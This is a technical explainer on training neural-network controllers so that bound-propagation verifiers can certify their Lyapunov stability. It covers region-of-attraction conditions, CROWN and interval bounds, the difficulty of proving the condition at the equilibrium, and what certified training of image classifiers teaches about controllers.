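# Training neural controllers so that bound propagation can verify their Lyapunov stability

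## What has to be proved to show that a neural controller is stable?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for its motors. In a neural controller, a neural network computes the commands. The controller is stable if, from any starting state within some range, the system settles at a chosen resting state and remains there. Simulation can make this plausible but can't prove it, because the range contains infinitely many starting states and only finitely many can be simulated.

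Proofs of stability usually use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state, much like an energy. The proof shows that this number falls at each step until the system comes to rest. In recent years researchers have trained neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, often jointly with the controller. A program called a verifier then checks the result by computing guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. These bounds are often too wide to prove a condition that is true, and their width depends partly on the controller and Lyapunov function that training produces.

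### The closed loop

The systems in this literature move in discrete steps, each 0.05 or 0.01 seconds long in the experiments of Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. At step t the system has a state x(t), a short list of numbers. For a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. The next state is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t)))

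where f describes the physics, which the researchers take as known, and u is the controller. Because the command itself depends only on the state, the next state depends on the current one alone. A proof can therefore look at single steps, for all states at once, and never has to follow a long trajectory. The equilibrium x* is the state that the closed loop maps to itself, such as the pendulum standing upright and still.

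Motors have limits, and the controller has to respect them. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, whose formulation Shi and colleagues adopt, write it as

u(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, u_lo, u_up)

φ is the network, u* is the command that holds the system at the equilibrium x*, and the clamp limits the controller's output to the range from u_lo to u_up. Subtracting φ(x*) makes the controller output u* at x* whatever the weights, so training cannot move the equilibrium. Each hidden layer has only eight neurons.

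### A quantity that must shrink

A Lyapunov function V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else. The Lyapunov condition requires that it fall by at least a fixed fraction κ (kappa, between 0 and 1) at every step:

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x(t))

With κ = 0.1, V shrinks by at least a tenth per step and falls below one per cent of its starting value within 44 steps. V is zero only at x*, so the state must converge to x*.

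That argument works only as long as the condition goes on holding at each new state. Verifiers check conditions over boxes, so one fixes a box B around the equilibrium, the region of interest, and a threshold ρ (rho), and considers the sublevel set

S = all x in B with V(x) < ρ

Suppose that every state in S satisfies the Lyapunov condition and has its next state in B. If x is in S and x′ is its next state, then V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ and x′ is in B, so x′ is also in S. The same reasoning applies to every later state, so the trajectory never leaves S (control theorists call such a set invariant), and V shrinks towards zero along it. S is therefore a certified part of the region of attraction (ROA), the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

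The proof must show that each step keeps the state inside the box B, as well as that V decreases. The boundary of B may cut through the region where V is below ρ, so a step that lowers V can still take the state out of B, where neither condition has been checked.

### Why the condition need not hold in the whole box

S depends on V, which is learned, and a verifier that accepts only boxes cannot take S as its input. Earlier work avoided this problem by using a stronger condition. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, required V to decrease over an entire box, except in a small region around the equilibrium, and then looked for a sublevel set of V inside the box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use the same approach. To ensure that a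 state in the sublevel set cannot leave the box in one step, they set the threshold to the lowest value of V on a ring around the box, wide enough to contain every possible next state outside it.

Yang and colleagues replaced this with a condition that every state x in B can meet in either of two ways:

(V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ

States with V at or above ρ pass automatically, because they lie outside the certified ROA and aren't needed to prove invariance. The verifier still works over a plain box, but it has to prove the decrease in V only for states inside S.

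One gain is a larger certified set, which Yang and colleagues illustrate with a single integrator, a point in the plane whose velocity the controller sets directly. The update is x′ = x + 0.1u, the controller is u = −x, V is the squared distance from the origin, κ is 0.1 and the box is the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. Then x′ = 0.9x, and V falls by 19 per cent per step. Every state in the square stays in the square, so the whole square, of area 4, is a certified ROA once ρ exceeds 2, the value of V at the corners. The older method certifies only the disc of radius 1, with an area of about 3.14, because any larger disc extends outside the square. The either/or condition is no easier to satisfy in this example, since V decreases over the whole square anyway, but it adds the corners to the certified set.

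The same effect appears with trained networks. Yang and colleagues took pendulum and path-tracking models trained with Wu and colleagues' code and verified them again under the new condition. The certified ROA grew, and because the networks had not changed, the whole gain came from the formulation.

Results on their harder system, a planar quadrotor, are evidence that the new condition is also easier to meet. Under the whole-box condition, projected gradient descent, a search for violating states that takes little compute, kept finding them throughout training, whether the controller received the full state or only lidar readings. Under the new condition, training on the lidar version soon reached a point where the search found none. The violations prove that those controllers failed the whole-box condition. Another controller might still have met it, but there is good reason to expect difficulty,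 because a large box in six or eight dimensions easily includes states from which the controller cannot recover. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the verifier that Yang and colleagues used, that the whole-box check is likely to fail even where a valid certificate exists.

If V is very large almost everywhere, nearly every state satisfies the condition just by having V ≥ ρ, and the certified ROA becomes very small. Shi and colleagues point this out and add a separate term to the training loss that rewards a larger sublevel set.

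### One function that measures the violation

For training and for verification it helps to fold the whole condition into one number. Write σ(z) for the larger of z and 0, the function known in machine learning as ReLU, and let the box run from lo_i to hi_i in coordinate i. Shi and colleagues define the violation function

g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), σ(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + Σ_i [σ(x′_i − hi_i) + σ(lo_i − x′_i)] }

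The sum after the comma adds up the violations in a step. Its first term is positive when V falls too little. Each term under the summation sign is positive when the next state is outside the box in that coordinate, and equals the distance outside. The ReLUs prevent a negative quantity from canceling a positive one. For example, if V falls by 0.5 more than the condition requires but the state leaves the box by 0.2, the sum is 0.2 with the ReLUs. Without them it would be −0.3, even though the state has left the box.

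The minimum expresses the "or" because it is at most zero whenever either of its terms is. Where V(x) ≥ ρ, ρ − V(x) is zero or negative, so g is too, regardless of the step. Where V(x) < ρ, g is positive exactly when the step fails. Stability on S therefore follows if g(x) ≤ 0 for every x in B. Yang and colleagues prove the equivalence for a version with an adjustable weight on the box terms.

Inside S, g is never negative, because ρ − V(x) is positive there and a sum of ReLUs is at least zero. Any controller that meets the condition has g = 0 throughout S, whether it does so by a wide margin or only just.

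### Making V positive by construction

The statement about g presupposes that V is zero at x* and positive elsewhere. Wu and colleagues had the verifier check positivity as a separate problem. Yang and colleagues avoid the check by building V in one of two forms:

V(x) = |φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ (εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)

In the upper form, φ_V is a neural network and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. In both forms, R is a matrix adjusted during training, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The eigenvalues of RᵀR can be zero but not negative, so adding εI makes them all positive. The matrix term is therefore positive for any x other than x*, and the absolute value in the network form can only add to it.

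The network form can take more varied shapes than the quadratic form, but Yang and colleagues find the quadratic often easier to train and interpret. Shi and colleagues use the network for the pendulum and for path tracking with state feedback, and the quadratic for larger systems. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test other constructions, including a network that is convex in its input, with an added norm term, and a network whose architecture keeps V between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from the equilibrium. All of these forms guarantee that V is positive away from the equilibrium, but a proof must still show that V decreases along trajectories.

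### When the controller cannot measure the state

So far the controller has received the true state, an arrangement called state feedback. Under output feedback it receives only a measurement y = h(x), such as the pendulum's angle without its velocity. A second network, the observer, then maintains an estimate x̂ of the state. In Yang and colleagues' design the estimate evolves as

x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), u(t)) + φ_obs(x̂(t), y(t) − h(x̂(t))) − φ_obs(x̂(t), 0)

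The observer uses the known physics to predict the next state from its estimate x̂, then corrects the prediction based on the difference between the actual measurement y and the measurement x̂ would have produced. When the two measurements agree, the φ_obs terms cancel, so a correct estimate stays correct. The controller receives both x̂ and y.

The proof treats the estimation error e = x̂ − x as part of the state. V, the box and g are then defined over the pair (x, e), which doubles the number of dimensions. The certified ROA becomes a set of pairs, each made up of a starting state and an initial error from which the system still converges to the equilibrium. Yang and colleagues assume that only the initial conditions are uncertain, so the guarantee does not cover noisy sensors or an inaccurate model.

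### The test systems

Wu and colleagues tested their method on four of the systems below, and Yang and colleagues added the quadrotor and the output-feedback versions. The boxes come from Shi and colleagues. Each box runs from minus to plus the listed value in every coordinate.

| System | Task | Dimensions | Commands | Region of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | swing a rod upright and hold it there | 2 | 1 | 12, 12 |
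| Path tracking | steer a planar vehicle along a path | 2 | 1 | 3, 3 |
| Cart-pole | balance a pole hinged to a moving cart | 4 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| PVTOL | stabilise a planar vertical take-off and landing aircraft | 6 | 2 | 0.75, 0.75, π, 4, 4, 3 |
| 2D quadrotor | hover in a vertical plane | 6 | 2 | 0.75, 0.75, π, 4, 4, 3 |
| Pendulum, output feedback | as above, from the angle alone | 4 | 1 | 0.7π, 0.7π, 0.175π, 0.175π |
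| 2D quadrotor, output feedback | keep a constant height, from lidar | 8 | 2 | 0.1, 0.2π, 0.2, 0.2π, 0.05, 0.1π, 0.1, 0.1π |

The lidar quadrotor has eight dimensions and not twelve because its state leaves out horizontal position and velocity.

Difficulty depends on the motor's strength as well as on the dimension. In the easy pendulum setting, the torque limit is 8.15 times the largest torque gravity can exert on the rod, so the motor can overcome gravity at any angle. For the output-feedback pendulum, the limit is one third of that gravity torque, so the motor can hold the rod still only within about 19 degrees of upright. Boxes with the same name also differ between papers. For the output-feedback pendulum under this tight limit, Yang and colleagues list a box that is smaller by a factor of 1.75 in each of its four dimensions, or about 9.4 in volume. Their state-feedback quadrotor box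 allows half the tilt.

### True, and still unproved

A verifier computes a certified bound on g over a box, rather than the true maximum. The bound is guaranteed to be at least as large as g everywhere in the box, so the proof succeeds if the bound is zero or less. The bound's looseness is the amount by which it exceeds the maximum.

A one-dimensional version of the single integrator shows the effect. With x′ = 0.9x, V = x² and κ = 0.1, V(x′) − 0.9V(x) equals −0.09x², which is never positive, so the Lyapunov condition holds everywhere. For x between 0.5 and 1, V(x′) is at most 0.81 and V(x) is at least 0.25. Combining these separate bounds gives an upper bound of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.585, although with ρ above 1 the true maximum of g on this interval is 0. The certified bound is too high because it pairs the largest V(x′), at x = 1, with the smallest V(x), at x = 0.5. On the narrower interval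 from 0.95 to 1, the same calculation gives about −0.002, so the proof succeeds.

Narrowing the interval does not help at the equilibrium itself. For x between 0 and any positive b, this arithmetic gives 0.81b², which shrinks with b but never reaches zero. Existing methods handle the neighbourhood of x* differently. Yang and colleagues make their verifier favour splitting the box at the equilibrium, and Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance in their introductory example. Wu and colleagues leave out a small ball around x* and prove the weaker property that the system reaches the ball in finite time and keeps returning to it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also leave out a neighbourhood, and state that this does not establish asymptotic stability, meaning convergence to x* itself.

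Away from the equilibrium, a positive bound is inconclusive. The controller may violate the condition, or it may satisfy it everywhere, with a bound too loose to prove it. The verifier can only split the box into smaller pieces and try again. For Yang and colleagues' output-feedback quadrotor, proving that there were no violations took another 8.9 hours after their search had stopped finding any.

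## How does a verifier bound the Lyapunov condition, and why are the bounds loose?

The verifiers in this literature work on a computation graph, which breaks a formula into elementary operations, such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs, and records which operations use each result. For the Lyapunov condition, the graph contains the controller, the physics and two copies of V, one for the present state and one for the next. The physics can go in unchanged, whereas the mixed-integer solvers used in earlier work need a piecewise-linear approximation of it, as Yang and colleagues point out. Bound propagation also scales better with dimension. On Wu and colleagues' cart-pole and PVTOL networks, it took 129 and 217 seconds, compared with 448 and 1,935 for the mixed-integer method. On the two-dimensional systems, the times were similar.

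### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper bound through every operation. The upper bound of a sum is the sum of the upper bounds. The upper bound of a difference is the upper bound of the first term minus the lower bound of the second. IBP applies a ReLU to each bound separately. The pass takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice, and the resulting range always contains the true one. But IBP does not track which state produced which value.

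The one-dimensional single integrator, with x′ = x + 0.1u, u = −x and V = x², shows what this costs. Write D for the quantity that must not be positive:

D(x) = V(x′) − 0.9V(x) = −0.09x²

Let x lie between a and b, both positive. IBP finds that u is between −b and −a, and therefore that x′ is between a − 0.1b and b − 0.1a. The true range of x′ is narrower, from 0.9a to 0.9b. The interval is too wide because it allows for the state b together with the command −a, which the controller never gives at b. Squaring the ends gives

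D ≤ (b − 0.1a)² − 0.9a²

This bound is zero or less only if b/a is at most 0.1 + √0.9, about 1.049, so a box that starts at 0.95 can extend only to 0.996. On the interval from 0.95 to 1, a calculation that uses x′ = 0.9x directly narrowly verifies the condition, but IBP, which computes x′ from x and u, fails because its upper bound is 0.007.

### Straight lines in place of curves

CROWN propagates bounds that are linear functions of the state through the graph, while IBP propagates constant bounds. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights are already linear, so they introduce no error. CROWN bounds every other operation from above and below with straight lines (or planes, if it has two inputs) that hold over its input range.

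A squared term is easy to bound with straight lines. Its curve bends upward, so the chord between its end points lies above it and any tangent lies below it.

Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u. If u is at most zero, the output is 0, and if l is at least zero, the output is z, so the bounds are exact in both cases. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is called unstable, and the verifier bounds its output between two lines. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the outputs at l and u, and the lower line is αz, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. For a range from −1 to 1, the upper line is at 0.5 when z = 0, where the true output is 0. Yang and colleagues' networks use the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, and its bounding lines follow the same pattern.

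Sine's curvature changes sign, so the choice of bounding lines depends on the input range. Li and colleagues use the chord as the lower line and a tangent as the upper line when the range lies between 0 and π. They swap the two when it lies between −π and 0, and use tangents for both lines when 0 is strictly inside the range.

A product xy, with lower limits l_x and l_y, gets planes such as

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

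If l_x and l_y are the lower bounds of x and y, the product xy never falls below the plane l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y, because the gap between them is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which cannot be negative. The gap never exceeds the width of the x range times the width of the y range. A verifier needs several bounding rules at once for a planar quadrotor, since the quadrotor's sideways acceleration is proportional to the total thrust multiplied by the sine of the tilt.

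### From the output back to the state

To combine the lines, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes backwards. An upper bound on the output needs the upper line of every term with a positive coefficient and the lower line of every term with a negative one. In the example, V(x′) has coefficient 1 and gets its chord, while V(x) has coefficient −0.9 and gets a tangent, here at the midpoint of the box:

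V(x′) ≤ 0.9(a + b)x′ − 0.81ab

V(x) ≥ (a + b)x − (a + b)²/4

Now x′ = x + 0.1u and u = −x go in. The chord contributes 0.81(a + b)x and the tangent −0.9(a + b)x. Both are multiples of the same x, so they largely cancel:

D ≤ −0.09(a + b)x − 0.81ab + 0.225(a + b)²

The right-hand side is largest at x = a, where it equals −0.09a² + 0.225(b − a)². The true maximum of D is −0.09a², so the bound is loose by 0.225(b − a)². The proof succeeds if b/a is at most 1 + √0.4, about 1.63.

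The interval bound on the same box is loose by 1.8a(b − a) + (b − a)². Halving the width of a narrow box roughly halves this looseness, but divides the looseness of the linear bound by four.

Drawing the chord for V(x′) requires a range for x′ before the pass begins. Every nonlinear operation needs such an intermediate bound on its input. According to Li and colleagues, the simplest and tightest way to get one is to treat the operation's input as an output and run the same backward procedure from there. The recursion ends at the state, whose range is the box. IBP can supply intermediate ranges with less computation, but wider ranges make the lines fit less tightly. In the example, using the IBP range for x′ raises the final bound by 0.1(b − a)² and lowers the largest provable ratio from 1.63 to 1.53.

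The verifier can also adjust the lines, for example by choosing the slope α for an unstable ReLU or the point where a tangent touches the curve. A refinement called alpha-CROWN optimises these choices for each box. In the example, the best tangent point raises the ratio to 1.92.

The auto_LiRPA library carries out these passes for general computation graphs. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation. The resulting bound is differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so it can be used as a training loss.

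The table below shows how many boxes a verifier needs to cover the states from 0.01 to 1. The third column assumes that each box is as wide as the method can verify, and the last column assumes that the verifier keeps halving any box it cannot verify.

| Bounds | Largest provable b/a | Fewest boxes | Boxes with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.049 | 97 | 138 |
| Linear, intermediate range from intervals | 1.53 | 11 | 15 |
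| Linear, midpoint tangent | 1.63 | 10 | 14 |
| Linear, best tangent | 1.92 | 8 | 11 |

The difference grows with the number of dimensions. If intervals required cuts ten times finer along each coordinate of a four-dimensional system, they would require ten thousand times as many boxes.

### Where the looseness comes from

The bounds are loose mainly because the verifier bounds V(x′) and V(x) separately, although both depend on the same state. Linear bounds keep the shared dependence on x and lose only the curvature. In the example, all the remaining looseness comes from the tangent under V(x), because the worst case is at x = a, where the chord is exact.

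Even small relaxation errors can prevent the proof because the margin is narrow. The state changes only slightly in one short time step, so V(x′) and V(x) are nearly equal, and the proof depends on the difference between them. In the example, the margin is 9 per cent of V(x), so a relaxation error larger than that prevents the proof. The same error would be harmless if the verifier only had to show that V(x′) was below a threshold far above it.

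Trained networks add unstable neurons. For the state-feedback pendulum, Yang and colleagues use a controller with 32 hidden neurons and a Lyapunov network with 40. The Lyapunov network appears twice in the graph, so there are 112 activations, each of which can be unstable. The clamp on the command and the absolute values in V also have kinks, so they need similar bounding lines.

The physics and the sensors are also nonlinear. In the lidar quadrotor, each of the six rays measures the height divided by the cosine of an angle, clipped to between 0 and 5 metres. The observer compares these readings with those predicted from its state estimate, so the computation graph contains the calculation for each ray twice.

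These errors build up because V(x′) is computed in steps, and each step starts from the bounds of the one before. A loose range for the command widens the range for the next state, which leaves more neurons unstable in the second copy of V, and those neurons get looser bounding lines. The weights between layers can also enlarge the errors. A controller can therefore satisfy the condition by a wide margin and still be hard to verify if its weights are large or many of its neurons switch within a small region.

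The bounds tighten as the box shrinks. Over a narrower range, the chords and tangents lie closer to the curve, and many neurons have inputs that stay on one side of zero, where their linear bounds are exact.

### Splitting the state box

alpha,beta-CROWN begins with a projected gradient descent search for a violating state. If the search finds none, the verifier computes bounds over the whole region of interest. When these are inconclusive, as they nearly always are on a region this large, branch-and-bound begins. The verifier cuts the box into smaller ones, bounds each of them, discards those it can prove and cuts the rest again. It goes on searching for violations inside the smaller boxes. The run ends with a proof, a violating state or, when time runs out, no answer.

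A box passes if V is at least ρ throughout it, or if the step succeeds throughout it. A box that crosses the edge of the sublevel set may satisfy neither condition, because some of its states have V below ρ while others lie outside the set, where V may rise. Even exact bounds would then fail to verify the box, and the verifier has to split it along the edge until each piece satisfies one of the conditions. Splitting is easier if V also falls just outside the sublevel set, because states there can satisfy both.

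Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which side of a box to halve. The simpler rule picks the longest side, but which side is longest depends on the units of each coordinate. The other rule uses the linear bound that the verifier has just computed. It multiplies the absolute value of the bound's slope a_i in each coordinate i by the width of the box in that coordinate, then picks the side with the largest product, because the bound varies most along that side. The researchers usually prefer this rule, though it doesn't always help.

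Cutting the state box is practical only because these systems have few states. Halving every side ten times gives about a million boxes in two dimensions and about 10²⁴ in eight. Branch-and-bound needs far fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it cuts only where the bounds fail, but the number still grows quickly with dimension. Cutting the input is therefore impractical for images with thousands of pixels, where verifiers usually split on neurons instead. One subproblem assumes that a ReLU's input is negative and the other that it is positive, so the relaxation of that neuron is exact in both. Shi and colleagues note that alpha,beta-CROWN normally splits on neurons, but that cutting the input has worked for many low-dimensional systems.

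When the system has few state variables, cutting the input box has advantages over splitting neurons. A cut along one coordinate narrows the range of every operation that depends on it, including the sines and products, whereas splitting a neuron directly fixes only that neuron. V(x′) and V(x) also vary less within a smaller box, so bounding them separately adds less error. Since each piece is still a box, a GPU can process tens of thousands of them at once.

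In Shi and colleagues' verification runs, the number of boxes ranges from 12 for the pendulum with a strong motor to about 2.7 billion for the lidar quadrotor. Their verifier can start from pieces into which training has already cut the region, so the low count for the pendulum doesn't mean that it is almost provable in one go.

Loose bounds can also shrink the ROA that is certified for the same controller. Yang and colleagues search for the largest provable threshold ρ by bisection, running the verifier on each candidate. If a run fails to produce a proof for any reason, including loose bounds, the procedure tries a smaller ρ. The instructions with their released code include a pendulum example in which bisection raises the threshold from 603.5, the value suggested by training, to 708.1, with 100 seconds allowed for each run.

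### The equilibrium

At x* the state does not move, so V(x′), V(x) and D are all zero. Any valid upper bound on D over a box containing x* is therefore at least zero, and it can prove the condition on that box only if it is exactly zero.

Neither method can meet this requirement in the example. On the box from 0 to b, the midpoint tangent gives a bound of 0.225b², which is positive however small b is, and intervals give a larger one. Moving the tangent doesn't help. The bound is zero at x = 0 only if the tangent touches the parabola there, but the parabola is flat at that point, so the bound at x = b is then 0.81b². The same problem arises for any smooth V in any number of dimensions when V(x′) and V(x) are bounded separately by linear functions. V is flat at its minimum x*, so a linear lower bound that is exact there cannot rise as the state moves away.

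When the verifier splits a box at the equilibrium, as Yang and colleagues' splitting rule encourages, x* becomes a corner of the neighbouring boxes. This can make the proof succeed if V has a kink at x*. In the example, if V = |x| and κ is lowered to 0.05, then on a box from 0 to b, V equals x and D equals −0.05x, so the linear bound is exact and proves the whole box at once. If the box extends to both sides of zero, the verifier has to bound the absolute value with a chord, and the proof fails. With a quadratic V, which Yang and colleagues use for the quadrotor, splitting at the equilibrium is not enough.

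Li and colleagues avoid the impossible demand by allowing a small tolerance, so the verifier has to show only that D < 10⁻⁶, with κ = 0.1. If this holds at every step, V after t steps is at most 0.9ᵗ times its starting value plus 10⁻⁵. The system therefore approaches the set where V is at most 10⁻⁵, which for V = x² means within about 0.003 of the equilibrium. This does not prove that the system converges to the equilibrium itself.

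A verifier can also skip a small region around x*, as it does in Yang and colleagues' released code. Their paper states the condition for every state in the region of interest, but the instructions with the code exclude a hole around the origin, by default 0.1 per cent in size, because V is so close to zero there that the verifier may have numerical problems. The published log for the four-dimensional pendulum lists eight sub-regions. Cutting a small box out of the middle of a larger one leaves two slabs per dimension, or eight in four dimensions, which suggests that the published models were verified in the same way.

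The proof leaves out the hole, so it shows only that V keeps falling until the state enters the hole. After that, because time is discrete, the state could in principle jump anywhere. One further bound would rule this out by showing that every state in the hole has its next state inside the certified ROA. This should be easy, because the state hardly moves near x* and V is far below ρ there. The system would then always come back to the hole, which is still weaker than convergence to x*. The difference may be negligible in practice, but this computation alone does not establish everything in the paper's theorem.

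Shi and colleagues also state their guarantee for the whole region, and their main text describes no special treatment of the equilibrium. They use a quadratic V for the larger systems, so separate linear bounds cannot complete the proof at the equilibrium without a tolerance, an excluded region around it or an additional argument.

An excluded region is harmless only if it is small. Wu and colleagues meant to exclude only the PVTOL states in which every coordinate had magnitude below 0.1, which make up one millionth of the box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. Yang and colleagues found that the code tested the smallest magnitude instead of the largest, so it skipped every state with any coordinate of magnitude below 0.1. In six dimensions this removes 47 per cent of the box, including a slab around each coordinate plane that trajectories may have to cross. After the correction, training on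 PVTOL no longer succeeded.

In continuous time, a hole defined by V itself gives a cleaner result. Li and colleagues describe a theorem that requires V to decrease only in the shell where V lies between a small value c₁ and a larger value c₂. The motion must also not point outward wherever the set with V at most c₂ meets the boundary of the box. Every trajectory that starts in this set then enters the smaller set, where V is at most c₁, in finite time and stays there. It cannot leave because it moves continuously, so V would have to increase within the shell. They say that this "essentially" proves a region of attraction because the inner set is tiny in practice, but the theorem does not prove convergence to x*. A discrete-time system can jump over the shell, so the argument would also need a bound on where states in the inner set go next.

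A local argument can fill the hole and recover full convergence. Write y for x − x*, let V be yᵀPy for some matrix P, and suppose that the closed loop near the equilibrium is smooth and close to y′ = Ay. Then

D = yᵀ(AᵀPA − (1 − κ)P)y + r(y)

The remainder r is at most C‖y‖³ for some constant C, so it shrinks faster than the quadratic term near x*. If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets is −m, with m positive, then D is negative for every nonzero y shorter than m/C. One eigenvalue calculation and a bound on C therefore cover a whole ball around x*, and the verifier only has to check the states outside it.

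*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) splits the verification in this way for continuous-time systems. Outside a small ball around the equilibrium, it uses an interval-based solver, which is also too conservative near the equilibrium. Inside the ball, it linearises the system and solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices whose eigenvalues must not be negative. Together, the two parts prove asymptotic stability, provided that the ball covered by the local argument is at least as large as the one the solver leaves out.

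Bounds on curvature work on the same principle but can verify larger boxes. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, argue that bounds using only values and slopes are usually too conservative for Lyapunov conditions. They build networks with a fixed limit on how fast the output can change, and use that limit to bound the second and third derivatives. In the running example, the second derivative of V(x′) is 1.62 and that of 0.9V(x) is 1.8. Computing them separately and subtracting still gives −0.18, so D curves downward everywhere. D and its slope are both zero at x = 0, so D is never positive, and a single box of any size is enough, even one that contains the equilibrium.

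The limit on the networks makes them less expressive, but Wei and colleagues accept this in exchange for faster verification. They still require V to fall only outside a small ball around the equilibrium, because the disturbances to their systems need not vanish there. They prove that the state ends up within a fixed distance of the equilibrium and remains there. Without disturbances, the ball can shrink to a point, and their condition becomes the ordinary one for asymptotic stability.

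## What did training against bounds achieve in image classification, and what differs in control?

Certified training means training a network to lower its certified bounds. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which may change their answer when someone alters every pixel by an amount too small to see. Their results show what minimising a bound does to a network, but the differences between classifiers and controllers affect which lessons carry over.

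### The worst-case loss

A classifier f gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The ball of radius ε around an image x₀ of class y is the set of all images in which every pixel value differs from that of x₀ by at most ε. Despite its name, this set is geometrically a box, so a verifier can bound the network over it just as it bounds a controller over a box of states. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual values of ε are 2/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range.

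The margin over a wrong class i is m_i(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x). The classifier is robust at x₀ if every margin is positive throughout the ball. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

L(x) = ln(1 + Σ_i exp(−m_i(x)))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Training for robustness should minimise the largest value of L in the ball. Computing that value exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out, so researchers approximate it from below or from above:

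L(x_adv) ≤ max L(x) ≤ ln(1 + Σ_i exp(−b_i))

Adversarial training minimises the left side, where x_adv is an adversarial image that PGD finds in the ball. Certified training minimises the right side, where b_i is a lower bound on the margin m_i over the whole ball. In control, the left side corresponds to training on counterexamples and the right side to training on certified bounds on g.

### Why the gradient tightens the bound

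The certified loss depends on both the true worst case and the looseness of the bound, so gradient descent on it reduces their combined effect. A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and output w₁x − w₂x shows how this differs from adversarial training. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, the output is x, so its true maximum is 1. IBP bounds the two terms separately and gets an upper bound of 3 + 2 = 5.

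Suppose training aims to make the maximum as small as possible. Adversarial training finds x = 1 and lowers w₁ while raising w₂ at the same rate, until both are 2.5. The true maximum is then 0, but the interval bound is still 5. Certified training lowers |w₁| + |w₂|, so both weights shrink at the same rate until w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. By then the bound has fallen to 1 and equals the true maximum, which hasn't changed. The true maximum starts to fall only with further training.

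Similarly, for a whole layer, IBP turns inputs with half-widths δ into outputs with half-widths |W|δ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Lowering an upper bound therefore pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to the width of the interval it multiplies. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites work showing that IBP-based training tightens propagated bounds, while training methods without IBP do not.

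The effect is large in practice. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that tunes and verifies competing methods in the same way, reports results for a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. After adversarial training, the network's standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 88.67 per cent, and it classified 72.41 per cent of images correctly under every attack. Yet the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. After IBP training, the network classified 56.10 per cent correctly under attack and the verifier certified 55.99 per cent, so almost none remained unresolved, but standard accuracy fell to 67.49 per cent.

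*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a similar result with another verifier. An adversarially trained network with 88.23 per cent standard accuracy was provably robust on only 1.2 per cent of the first 500 test images. The provably robust share was 17.4 per cent on the 200-class TinyImageNet dataset with ε = 1/255, so adversarially trained networks are not always this hard to verify.

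The case for certified training is weaker in control. Yang and colleagues trained their controllers on violations found by PGD and still verified them, though slowly in the largest case. Their networks are tiny and the proof covers at most eight dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs and usually millions of weights. Since a proof is possible without certified training, certified training can only help in control by shortening verification or enlarging the certified ROA.

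### From intervals to CROWN-IBP

Gowal and colleagues (2018) and Mirman and colleagues (2018) introduced training on interval bounds. To keep training stable, Gowal's group started with ε = 0 and raised it over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one. Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed CROWN-IBP, which computes the intermediate ranges with interval bounds and then makes a single backward CROWN pass from the output. This avoids most of CROWN's computation. During training, CROWN-IBP gradually switches to pure interval bounds.

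Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) shortened the period in which ε grows. They scaled the initial weights so that intervals keep a steady width from layer to layer, added a penalty that controls which neurons are active, and normalised the inputs to every ReLU layer. According to Mao and colleagues, every later IBP-based method in their benchmark uses these techniques.

The scaling should matter less for small controllers. A layer multiplies an interval's width by the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron. For random weights of the usual size, this sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is around 3 for eight inputs and around 30 for a thousand. Controllers also have fewer layers, so the growth compounds less.

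### Tighter bounds that train worse

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found that tighter bounds trained worse networks. They trained the same small network on handwritten digits with five kinds of bounds, and certified each network with the bounds used to train it. IBP training certified 86.8 per cent of the test images and CROWN training 70.2 per cent, even though CROWN certifies far more than IBP on an ordinarily trained network. Training with CROWN-IBP's bounds throughout, without switching to IBP, certified 75.4 per cent.

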